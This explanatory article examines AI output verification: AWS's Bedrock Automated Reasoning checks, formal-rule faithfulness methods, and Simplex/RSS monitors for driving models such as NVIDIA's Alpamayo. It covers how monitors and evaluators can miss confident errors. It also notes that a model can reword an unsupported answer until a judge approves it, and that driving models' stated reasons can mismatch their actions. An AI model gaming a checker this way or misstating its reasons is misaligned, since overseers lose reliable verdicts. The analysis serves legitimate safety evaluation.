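AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in its launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Bedrock is Amazon's platform for building applications on language models, and Guardrails is its set of safety checks. AWS also put the figure in the title of its launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). It repeated the claim almost word for word in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

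The 99% figure matches only the soundness rate. Most readers would take it to mean that the service recognizes 99 of every 100 correct answers, but in the main test it recognized 15 of every 100. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. A program that approved everything would have scored 67%.

Amazon says "up to", so a simple, well-vetted policy might get better results than those in the tests. But in the Sydney notice, Amazon doesn't explain how it measured the figure, and it promises "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing" without mentioning that language models do the translation. A company choosing a checker for its own chatbot would learn much more from the test results than from the notice.

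### The solver against model judges

An and colleagues ran other verifiers on the same items, including the sampling method SelfCheckGPT and model judges that read the policy document and gave a verdict directly. The judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

| Method | Correct approvals | False approvals | Soundness rate | Recall | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
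| Logic, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Logic, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| One judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 86.3% | 10.8% |

The strictest logic setting, in the top row, approves so little that comparing it with the judges is misleading. The single logic translation is a fairer comparison with the three agreeing judges because their recall is similar. Their soundness rates are 98.4% and 98.2%, respectively, and about the same share of their approvals is wrong. On these items, with unvetted rules, the solver did no better than asking a language model three times.

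The higher soundness rate at the top therefore comes from requiring the translations to agree, mostly because this rule approves fewer answers. It cut false approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Discarding approvals at random until 169 correct ones remained would have left about 14 false ones. The agreement rule left only about four fewer, a difference that could easily be chance.

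LINC, an older system that also translates text into logic, had the highest soundness rate in the comparison, 99.9%, with one false approval. But it approved only 6.6% of the correct answers and produced no verdict on 696 of the 1,689 items.

The strongest alternative is the judge with extended thinking, which reasoned at length before giving its verdict. It approved nearly four times as many answers as the strictest logic setting, and only a slightly larger share of its approvals were wrong. For a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, the strictest logic setting is better only if a wrong approval does more than about 50 times as much harm as a correct approval does good. That could be true for answers about a loan or a medical benefit, but probably not for answers about the price of a park ticket.

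Formal rules may help even without a solver. In a separate run, An and colleagues gave three agreeing judges the automatically written rules in place of the policy document. False approvals fell from 26 to 18 and correct approvals from 304 to 259, so the share of approvals that were wrong fell from 7.9% to 6.5%. When the judges had both the rules and the document, the share was 9.4%. These differences are small, but they suggest that some of the benefit of formalization may come from stating the policy clearly.

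Unlike the judges, the solver gives reasons that can be checked. It returns the rules behind a Valid or Invalid verdict, and a separate theorem prover can confirm the reasoning. For a Satisfiable verdict, it returns a concrete counterexample. A judge's explanation can be fluent but wrong, like the two that approved the chatbot's "no" at the park. Auditors and regulators may value a checkable reason even if the solver and the judges have the same error rate.

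### Revising or passing on rejected answers

Amazon responds to the low recall by arguing that a rejection isn't a failure, because the chatbot can revise its answer using the service's feedback or pass the customer to a human agent. An and colleagues argue that in regulated industries, a false approval such as "you qualify at 0% interest" does far more harm than a needless referral.

The argument is sound if the operator has enough staff to handle the referrals. With a recall of 15%, most correct answers go to revision or to staff, so the chatbot saves little work unless revision succeeds often.

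An and colleagues tested revision on policies from six businesses, using rules that people had vetted. A language model rewrote each rejected answer using the solver's feedback. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, because the counterexample shows the model which condition is missing. In the park example, the feedback would point to the credits.

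The chance of success depended heavily on the original verdict. Within five rounds, 83% of Invalid answers and 69% of Satisfiable ones became Valid, compared with only 25% of those with ambiguous translations and none of the Impossible ones. Rewording an answer helps little if the policy model lacks a variable or contains contradictory rules.

The 46% counts answers that the service itself approved, so it doesn't show how many were correct. Repeated attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to be approved. In a similar experiment on the ConditionalQA items, the service approved 10.5% of answers at first and 23.6% after ten rounds. Three agreeing model judges then rejected roughly four in ten of the final answers that the service had approved. Many of these rejections were probably mistaken, since the judges had rejected about two-thirds of the correct answers in the main test, but the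 disagreement is large enough to warrant a human check.

The 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer are better evidence, because people had labeled them. Each method now assessed answers revised with its own feedback. After ten rounds of revision, the logic service had approved an answer to one of the 14 questions, three judges that had to agree had approved answers to nine, and a single judge using the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had approved answers to all of them. The logic service approved less than a third as many answers overall as the three judges, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. A model can probably reword an unsupported answer until a judge approves it, whereas a Valid verdict requires the conclusion to follow from the rules.

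### Vetting an airline's refund policy

An and colleagues also measured how much human vetting helps, using Ryanair's refund policy and 62 test items. The items came from the policy's wording, a language model and three people.

| 62 test items | Rules as first written | Rules after vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals (of 44) | 11 | 20 |
| False approvals (of 18) | 2 | 0 |
| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |
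| Soundness rate | 96.8% | 100% |

Vetting took several hours of work. One problem came from a broad rule early in the document that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Later passages list exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The language model had made both the rule and the exceptions absolute, so the premises of a question about denied boarding contradicted the policy model and the verdict was Impossible. The service returned the two conflicting rules, so the people vetting them could see where to add the exception.

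Other problems lay in the policy itself. Passengers may get a refund when a departure is at least five hours late, but the policy does not make clear whether those who took the delayed flight also qualify, so someone at the airline has to decide. Formalizing the policy also exposes such gaps, which is useful because the airline's human agents face the same ambiguity.

Recall improved substantially, although more than half of the correct answers still weren't approved. Soundness was perfect, with no false approvals, but the test included only 18 faulty items, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 15%. Only about a third of the tests were held out from the vetting, so some of the improvement may come from repairs aimed at the other tests. The experiment didn't include model judges, so it doesn't show whether a solver with vetted rules would beat them.

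Amazon has since tried to reduce the manual work. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes two automatic procedures. One changes the rules until the policy model passes the customer's tests, and the other rewrites variable descriptions that often lead to ambiguous translations. Automatic repair makes the choice of tests more important, because a policy model can pass every test and still be wrong about a case the tests don't cover.

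### Limits in daily use

Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, mainly because it needs several calls to language models. This delay is noticeable in a live chat, and the customer can't start reading in the meantime because the service checks only complete answers.

AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, lists further limits. The service works only in English, and a source document can have at most 50,000 characters, so customers must split longer policies. The service returns a verdict but doesn't block answers, so the customer's own software has to decide whether to send an answer, revise it or call in a person.

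A Valid verdict covers only what the policy's variables express. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the check may return Valid. An approved answer about a refund could also contain a false sentence about baggage if the policy covers only refunds. Readers who see the whole answer marked as approved would probably assume that the baggage sentence was checked too.

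### Putting the rules in the prompt: VERAFI

*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) uses the same kind of rules differently, in a system that answers questions about company accounts. The two researchers, who also work for AWS, used Automated Reasoning checks to generate more than 80 rules on accounting standards, securities regulation and arithmetic. One rule defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets.

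VERAFI then puts rules into the language model's prompt, with an instruction to verify its calculations against them. No solver or other separate verifier checks the finished answer, despite the word "verified" in the system's full name. The printed prompt template contains only the plain-English version of each rule, so the model receives something close to a list of textbook definitions.

A model judge scored all the answers for factual correctness. Answers based on retrieved documents alone scored 52.4%. Adding a calculator, a programming tool and web search raised the score to 90.4%, and adding the rules raised it to 94.7%.

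The last gain, 4.3 points, may not be real. The questions concerned only four companies, and the paper doesn't state how many there were. But many of its retrieval scores are multiples of 1/21, such as 0.381 and 0.619, which suggests about 21 questions. If so, each question is worth about 4.8 points, and a single changed grade could account for the gain. The much larger gain from tools is more convincing, and part of it comes from having a program do exact calculations.

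Rules in a prompt add little delay and don't reject correct answers, so they avoid the main drawbacks of Amazon's service. But they can't stop a wrong answer. If the model fails to follow a rule or misapplies it, the user still receives the answer.

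## Whether the formal rule matches what people meant: entailment graphs

A solver can be right about a formula that misstates the rule, and even the matching translations in Amazon's service don't exclude this.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must sort a list. If the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. A proof that the program meets this specification would be valid but worthless, because it wouldn't show that the program sorts its input.

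The solver's result often does not reveal such errors. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared 950 formulas that language models had written for 197 problems, each with a reference formula. In 260 cases, the solver returned the same result for both formulas even though they were not equivalent.

### Rules to enforce and assumptions to rely on

A formula can be safe without matching the intent exactly. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) argues that the required relationship between the two depends on how people use the formula.

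A company that enforces a formula rejects everything that breaks it. The formula must therefore be at least as strict as the intent, or the company could accept cases that violate it. If the formula is too strict, the company only rejects some acceptable cases.

The opposite holds when someone uses a formula as an assumption about another party's system. The formula must then be no stronger than what that party intended to guarantee. Suppose a customer assumes that every request to a payment service carries a signed token, but the service's policy only requires some valid credential. The customer may then build something unsafe by relying on a guarantee the provider never gave.

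With *f* for the formula, *s* for the intended meaning, *c* for the context and ⊨ for "entails", the two conditions are

$$\text{enforce: } f \land c \models s \qquad\qquad \text{rely on: } s \land c \models f$$

### Ordering the candidates

Acar and Goldweber's main example is the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model could turn it into several different formulas:

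| Candidate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| TLS + token | Mutual TLS (both sides present certificates) and a signed token that authorizes payments |
| TLS + address | Mutual TLS and a network address on an approved list |
| TLS | Mutual TLS |
| Credential | Any valid credential, such as a key, token or certificate |
| Credential on arrival | A valid credential on every request that actually arrives |

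A solver can order these by strictness without interpreting the original sentence. The first two candidates each entail TLS, but neither entails the other. TLS entails Credential, because a certificate is a credential, and Credential entails Credential on arrival. The result is an *entailment graph*, whose edges lead from stricter formulas to looser ones.

To find a rule to enforce, the program starts with the strictest candidates and tries to loosen them. If *u* is the stricter formula on an edge and *v* the looser one, the cases that *v* newly allows are

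$$v \land \neg u$$

The solver constructs this formula, and a language model then judges whether the newly allowed cases still satisfy the sentence in its context. If *u* is strict enough, *v* is strict enough exactly when the answer for these new cases is yes, because *u* already allowed every other case that *v* allows.

Suppose the service takes card payments on an open network. No approved list could cover every legitimate address, which rules out TLS + address. The industry's security standard also requires proof that a caller may make payments. Loosening TLS + token to TLS would allow requests with a certificate but without this proof, so the model's output is no, and the company enforces TLS + token.

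A second search, from the loose end towards the strict end, finds the strictest claim that a customer can rely on. The same graph serves every context:

| Context | Loosest rule to enforce | Strictest claim to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments, open network | TLS + token | TLS + token |
| Trusted internal network | Credential | Credential on arrival |
| Two independent layers required | TLS + token, or TLS + address | TLS |

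For card payments, the two searches meet, so the context determines what the sentence means. On the internal network, they leave a gap containing services that have authenticated every request so far without having to. A newly installed service with no checks is one of them, because it has received no requests. Someone can then ask the policy's owner whether the checks must be in place before the first request arrives. Semantic entropy would measure only how much the candidates disagree.

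### A wrong "no" and a wrong "yes"

If the model wrongly answers "no", the search for a rule to enforce ends early, so the company gets a stricter rule than it needs and loses some precision. If the model wrongly answers "yes", the search moves to a formula that allows a violation.

A "yes" answer in the third context seems to be wrong. Acar and Goldweber have the model answer that a requirement for two layers guarantees mutual TLS, but a signed token and an approved address would also meet that requirement. A customer who relied on mutual TLS could therefore be mistaken.

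The central theorem is that if the model never accepts a step that fails, every formula from the first search is safe to enforce and every formula from the second is safe to rely on. The proof for the first search starts from a formula that allows nothing, which is strict enough, and shows that each step the model correctly accepts keeps the formula strict enough. Poor candidates don't make the result unsafe, but they will make the rule needlessly strict or leave the search without a usable rule.

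Acar and Goldweber checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The theorem does not show that any real language model meets its condition. It also assumes that the sentence has a correct formal reading, and no proof can show that a formula has the same meaning as an English sentence.

They measured how often the condition holds on a small set of AWS rules. Of the 30 steps that the model accepted, a solver confirmed 22, found one wrong and could not decide seven because some of the context was still in ordinary language. The wrong step didn't affect which rule the program chose. But if one in 23 accepted steps is wrong and errors are independent, a path of five steps has about a 20% chance of including at least one that the model wrongly accepted.

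### Tests on cloud configurations

Acar and Goldweber started with 64 written safety rules for AWS resources such as databases and storage. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten formulas for each rule and also answered the questions about each step, and a majority of five votes decided each answer. For 44 rules, all the valid formulas were equivalent, so no choice was needed, though the formulas could still share a mistake. After the researchers deployed complying and violating configurations to see how AWS treated them, an expert judged the choices for the other 20 rules.

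They compared the graph with two other ways of choosing a formula. Majority vote takes the largest group of equivalent formulas, and Universal Self-Consistency has a language model read all the candidates and pick the most consistent one. They also ran a version without the graph, in which the same model judged each candidate separately and the program kept the loosest one that passed.

| Method (20 rules) | Matches expert's choice | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejects every candidate |
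|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Same model, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The graph was safe in all 20 cases, while majority vote was unsafe in 25% and Universal Self-Consistency in 10%. One rule required logging for all "methods" (types of request) in a part of a web service. Seven of the ten formulas for this rule, including the four in the largest group, accepted a configuration with no methods. The other three required at least one method and logging for every method. Majority vote chose the largest group, but AWS treats a configuration without logging as a violation.

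The version without the graph is the best evidence that the ordering itself helps. If the model had answered every question correctly, this version would have made the same choices as the graph. In practice, it was unsafe in 25% of cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. For three rules, the model approved a looser formula while rejecting a stricter one that entails it. Judging the difference between two formulas seems easier for a model than judging a whole formula against a sentence.

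With only twenty cases, the graph's true unsafe rate could be as high as about 14%, and the difference between none and two unsafe choices could easily be due to chance. Safety alone is also easy to achieve, since a rule that combined the demands of every candidate would usually be strict enough. The 18 matches with the expert's choice therefore matter as much as the absence of unsafe choices.

A larger test used 152 statements, made up of original rules and altered versions of them. A language model reviewed the graph's choices and flagged 13, which the researchers then inspected. Three were unsafe because of a wrong "yes" answer. In two of these, the rule required an encryption setting to be "ENABLED", but the model accepted the lower-case "enabled", which does not turn encryption on.

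In the other ten flagged cases, none of the candidates was strict enough, but the program returned one anyway. It starts from the strictest candidates without checking them, whereas the theorem's search checks every candidate before accepting it. Acar and Goldweber report 98% safety by counting these ten as abstentions. The program did not abstain, so their other figure, 91% (139 of 152), is fairer.

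Even that is an upper limit, because there may be more than three wrong answers. Nobody inspected the choices that the reviewing model did not flag. That model had also written the candidates and answered the questions, so it could have repeated its own misreadings in the review.

### Translating the formula back into English

A simpler test is to translate the formula back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original requirement. In claimcheck, one model describes the formula in English, and a second model compares that description with the requirement. The first model does not see the requirement, because a reader who expects a specification about sorting tends to interpret the formula as one. When Amster and colleagues showed the first model the requirement, the share of faulty formulas that the system caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

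Claimcheck was tested on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four formal languages. The score was the average of the share of faithful formulas accepted and the share of faulty formulas rejected. A single model given both texts and a list of harmless rewordings and common errors scored 83% to 89%, depending on the language, while claimcheck scored 88% to 93%. With the strongest judge tested, a version of claimcheck whose judge was also given the formula scored within one percentage point of the single model.

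Most of the gain came from accepting more of the faithful formulas, which helps little when false approvals are the main danger. The share of faulty formulas accepted fell from 7.7% to 5.5% for program specifications in the language Dafny, but rose from 4.1% to 11.6% for mathematical statements in Lean.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, add a third translation, from the new English text back into logic, so that an SMT solver can compare the two formulas. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. At first the formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After a model located and repaired the faulty step, this rose to 79–86%, and it was higher still when Claude located the errors in GPT-5.2's translations.

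Equivalence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the solver never compares either formula with the original sentence. If the first formula omits an exception, an accurate English translation of it will omit the exception too, as will the second formula, and the two formulas will match. One researcher, who did not know the solver's results, found a detail wrong in 1 of 14 formulas that had passed and 3 of 11 that had failed. Errors should be more common among the failures if the check works, but this difference is too small to establish much.

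Singh and colleagues tested this kind of round trip on 488 formulas. It separated faithful from unfaithful ones with an AUROC of 0.578, not much better than chance. A model they trained on formulas labeled by a solver scored 0.950, but the training needs reference formulas, and the model learns any misreadings in them. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also cautions that a round trip can succeed even when the first translation is wrong. Its own check compares the original with the back-translation clause by clause, in both directions.

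### Testing the formula on concrete cases

Raza and Milic-Frayling, in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025), test formulas much as a teacher might test a pupil's equation, by trying examples. One puzzle has the condition that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A language model writes a formula for the condition and, separately, one example that should satisfy it and one that should break it:

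- Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions, which the formula should allow.
- Stacy and Yolanda both repair televisions, which it should forbid.

If the model writes "for some type of machine" where it needed "for every type", the formula allows the second example. The solver detects this, and the model can use the failed example to repair the formula.

With GPT-4, all the formulas for a puzzle passed in 21.7% of law school admission questions and 75.2% of questions in an easier set. Every answer that passed was correct, once Raza and Milic-Frayling had fixed mistakes in the answer keys. But only about 50 of those answers were to law school questions, so the true error rate there could be up to about 6%. A correct multiple-choice answer also doesn't prove that the formula was right. Puzzles state all their conditions, whereas the meaning of "authenticated" depended on a security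 standard not mentioned in the sentence.

Two examples per condition can miss an error at a boundary. Ryanair's policy allows refunds for departures at least five hours late. A formula that requires *more than* five hours would pass tests at two hours and eight hours and fail only at exactly five. The entailment graph suggests a way to choose better examples. The solver can find a case where two candidate formulas give different results, and a person can decide which result is correct.

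### Giving people something they can review

In *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a person or a model reviews access rules by approving short conditions one at a time, each shown next to the sentence it came from. The program combines the conditions into "floors", requests that the final policy must allow, and "ceilings", the most it may allow. A language model then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against both. The policy was equivalent to the reference in 89% of 200 test cases, compared with 66% when the same model wrote it directly.

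The method still depends on an early choice of vocabulary. In one example, a musician lets band members download an album. If the program records "band member" as a role that a user either has or lacks, members of any band can download it. Every later formula uses that vocabulary, so no later check can detect the mistake, and the reviewer has to notice it at the start.

People also need an accurate description of what a finished policy allows, and a model's explanation may not be accurate enough. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) had models explain AWS policies and then rebuild each policy from their own explanation. Even the best model failed to produce an equivalent policy about 6% of the time. Their tool, PolicySummarizer, computes the set of allowed requests exactly and lets a model simplify the description only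 if the result stays close to that set. In a user study, participants' accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change rose from 39% with the raw policy to 93% with the tool.

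## Driving models with a rule-based safety layer

Someone can review an access policy before it takes effect, but a driving model has to produce a new plan many times a second. If a verifier rejects a plan, the car still has to do something, whereas a chatbot can decline to answer. A safety layer for driving therefore needs a second controller and a way to tell when it should take over.

### Hallucination when the output is an action

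A driving model can react to an obstacle that isn't there, which resembles inventing a court case, or miss a real one, which resembles leaving something out of a clinical note. Some newer models also write a reason for each maneuver, and the reason may not match what the car does. For example, the model may write "slow down for the cyclist" while the car speeds up. This mismatch is a failure of faithfulness, although here the text has to agree with the car's movement rather than with a document.

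The best-known of these errors is *phantom braking*, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. In May 2022 NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, told Tesla that it had received 758 complaints about phantom braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars. A year later the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported 1,500 complaints about braking problems in Teslas. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, cites both figures in her IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*.

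Complaints don't give a rate, because they leave out uneventful journeys. Cummings adds that self-driving cars seem to have rear-end collisions at about twice the rate of human-driven cars. Part of that gap may come from reporting, since companies testing driverless cars generally have to report even minor collisions and human drivers often don't. Her later study of driverless-car crashes in California also found phantom braking, according to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025).

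Cummings argues that driving systems and language models share a fault. In her view, a driving system guesses the next steering or braking input much as a language model guesses the next word, and neither understands the situation. She describes two crashes involving robotaxis run by the company Cruise:

- In June 2022 a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn. At that car's speed, a turn was physically impossible. The car went straight on and hit the robotaxi, and people in both cars were injured.
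- In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected data from the car's lidar (a laser sensor) that located the bus correctly.

Not everyone accepts the comparison with language models. New Geography's *Do Driverless Cars Hallucinate Electric Sheep?* dismisses some public fears about driverless cars as groundless. Abuelsamid (2024), in *Automated Driving Isn't Magic and Shouldn't Be Treated as Such*, calls cars' perception networks "conceptually similar (but not identical)" to language models. The difference is that a chatbot asked for a stranger's birthday may have nothing to consult, whereas a car has cameras pointed at the road. A car that brakes for a shadow has misread its sensor data, a mistake that emergency-braking systems with no generative model also make.

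This objection seems right about the shadow but not about the bus. The lidar measured the bus's position correctly, but the model replaced it with a position based on what buses usually look like, which makes the error a faithfulness hallucination. The distinction between perceiving and generating also matters less for newer driving models, which generate the car's path directly.

### The Simplex architecture

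Control engineers worked on a similar problem long before chatbots. In the 1990s Lui Sha and others developed the *Simplex architecture* so that they could try new control software on a running system without risking an accident. It has three parts:

- a capable controller that normally runs the system, but that nobody has verified;
- a simpler controller that may perform less well, but that engineers have analyzed thoroughly and trust;
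- a monitor that hands control to the trusted controller when necessary.

The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller before a safe outcome becomes unreachable, which can be well before anything looks wrong. Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second (72 km/h) toward a stationary truck, and the trusted controller brakes at 4 m/s². The car needs 50 meters to stop, so if the monitor switches when the truck is 40 meters away, the car can't stop in time. Engineers therefore work out the set of states from which the trusted controller can still keep the system safe, and the monitor switches before the capable controller can take the system out of that set.

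The safety argument holds however often the capable controller hallucinates, provided that the monitor always switches to the trusted controller in time and the trusted controller works. The monitor only has to check whether the car could still recover from the plan's next step. This is much easier than judging whether the plan is good, and for a car following another car, the check has an exact answer.

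### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. The rule for following distance requires a gap large enough for the rear car to stop without a collision, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can:

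$$d_{\min} = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

Here *v*_r and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula allows for the rear car accelerating at up to *a* during that time and then braking at *b*_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *b*_max. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

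Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at at least 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. By the end of the reaction time, the rear car may have reached 21.5 m/s.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Meters |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the reaction time | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 0.4 |
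| Rear car's braking distance | 21.5² ÷ (2 × 4) | 57.8 |
| Front car's braking distance | 20² ÷ (2 × 8) | −25.0 |
| Safe following distance | | 43.2 |

In a Simplex design, the monitor can use this formula to determine when to switch to the trusted controller. The reaction time then covers the delay before that controller's brakes take effect, and *a* covers the worst the capable controller could do in the meantime.

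*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that cars obeying RSS do not collide longitudinally (along their lane) if they move as the proof's equations assume.

The following-distance rule deals with only some of a driving model's errors:

| Error | Does the rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| Braking for an imaginary obstacle | No, because braking doesn't shorten the gap ahead |
| Missing the car in front | Only if the monitor detects that car |
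| Giving a reason that doesn't match the maneuver | No, because the rule uses only positions and speeds |

A car that brakes for no reason thus obeys the rule, but a driver following too closely may hit it. RSS would hold that driver responsible for the collision, even though people in either car could be hurt.

### How Alpamayo produces a path

NVIDIA announced a family of driving models called Alpamayo in January 2026. Like other *vision-language-action models*, they take in camera images and text and produce a movement. They also take in the car's recent motion. An Alpamayo model first writes a short explanation, called a Chain of Causation, that links the driving decision to its causes. A second component, the action expert, then refines random noise in steps into a series of accelerations and curvatures. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), the resulting path has 64 points and covers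 the next 6.4 seconds.

The written explanation influences the path but does not determine it. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert draws on the language model's internal record of both the explanation and the original input. The path can therefore depend on something in the images that the explanation leaves out.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on the first model, describes extra training that rewards agreement between the model's reason and its driving. NVIDIA reports that consistency improved by 37%, but this relative gain doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the training ensures consistency, because it doesn't show how many mismatches remain. An engineer who uses the explanations to investigate a crash needs to know how many remain. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) includes a more demanding test, in which Alpamayo 1.5 must distinguish objects that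 are influencing the driving from objects that are merely visible. The benchmark also measures errors in the path when something in the scene changes.

### The evaluator

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said at the January launch that the car runs two driving systems in parallel. TechInformed (2026) reports that one is Alpamayo and the other is a more traditional, rule-based system. When confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to what Huang called a "simpler, safer guardrail system". NVIDIA confirms the general design in its account of the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where an AI system does the core driving and a "classical safety stack" runs beside it.

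Huang later explained the second system by saying that, however capable Alpamayo is, "we don't know what it can't do". Hawkins (2026) quotes this remark in *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* and disputes Huang's claim that the design is unique. Other companies also combine neural networks with explicit safety rules, as Waymo does in its robotaxis, while Tesla relies entirely on neural networks.

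Accounts differ on how the evaluator chooses. According to Huang, low confidence triggers the switch. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq said the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's. Ars Technica's *Hands off! An on-the-road demo of Mercedes' advanced new driver assist* describes a rule-based guardrail that catches any mistake in the AI's path before the car follows it.

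The difference matters because a switch triggered by low confidence would miss confident errors, just as semantic entropy does. Choosing partly by comfort could favor a smooth path over a safer one. The guardrail Ars Technica describes is closest to Simplex, but it would give the same assurance only if it tested whether the classical system could still recover. The real evaluator may combine all three, and outsiders can't tell what it guarantees without knowing the switching rule.

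Alpamayo also doesn't run in the car, although Huang's description suggests it does. In its launch announcement, NVIDIA calls the published models "teachers", which developers use to train smaller models for vehicles. In August 2026, the company expected the first production cars with these smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027.

### Cars, approvals and test results

Mercedes-Benz uses NVIDIA's two-part system in MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, which steers, brakes and changes lanes along a whole navigation route, including in cities. In January Huang expected the CLA with this technology to reach American customers within three months. By November Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* gave the first half of 2027 as the expected date for both the United States and Germany. Customers in China already have a product with the same name, but Mercedes developed it with Momenta, so their experience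 provides little evidence about NVIDIA's evaluator.

Germany's vehicle regulator, the KBA, approved the system in November 2026, and selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich get early access from December. *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) explains that the approval covers Level 2 driver assistance, in which the driver remains responsible. The approval therefore doesn't show that the evaluator can keep a car safe without a person watching.

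The CLA's five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program, is also limited evidence. NVIDIA says active safety features contributed to the score, but these mainly help to prevent or soften collisions, which is a different task from choosing a route through city traffic for half an hour.

NVIDIA has published more detailed results for the teacher models:

| Test | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
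|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the recorded path (lower is better) | 1.22 m | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| Score in simulated driving (higher is better) | 0.73 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The first row uses the best of six paths that the model generates for each scene, but a car can drive only one. The second row is a more realistic test because the simulated scene responds to the model's driving. Only the improvement from version 1 to 1.5 is clear in that row, since the ranges for the two newer models overlap. On a separate test of reasoning about unfamiliar scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433, while OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502.

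The paper on the first model also found that writing a reason improved planning accuracy by up to 12% in difficult cases, compared with a version that produced only a path. NVIDIA also reports a 35% reduction in close encounters in simulation. These results support the use of written reasoning, but they don't measure what the classical system adds. To measure that, NVIDIA would have to run the same scenes with and without the classical system and count the collisions it prevented and the times it took over needlessly.

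Reports from the road don't separate the AI's performance from the classical system's either. *I tested Nvidia's Tesla Full Self-Driving competitor* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a smooth ride of about 40 minutes through San Francisco. An NVIDIA executive said that drivers had to take over about as often as in Tesla's system, but gave no figures. A low number of takeovers could mean either that the AI rarely errs or that the classical system often corrects it.

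### When the monitor misperceives the road

An RSS check is only as accurate as the positions and speeds it uses. An articulated bus is typically about 6 meters longer than an ordinary one. If a monitor made the same assumption as Cruise's model, it could calculate a gap of 46 meters when the true gap was 40. The rule in the worked example would approve 46 meters but reject 40.

A monitor can allow for small errors by using the worst plausible values. If the measured gap could be off by 2 meters and the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the required distance in the example rises from 43.2 to 47.6 meters. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the formal side of RSS, cites a variant called PURSS that accounts for uncertain perception. Such margins don't help if the monitor misses a car entirely.

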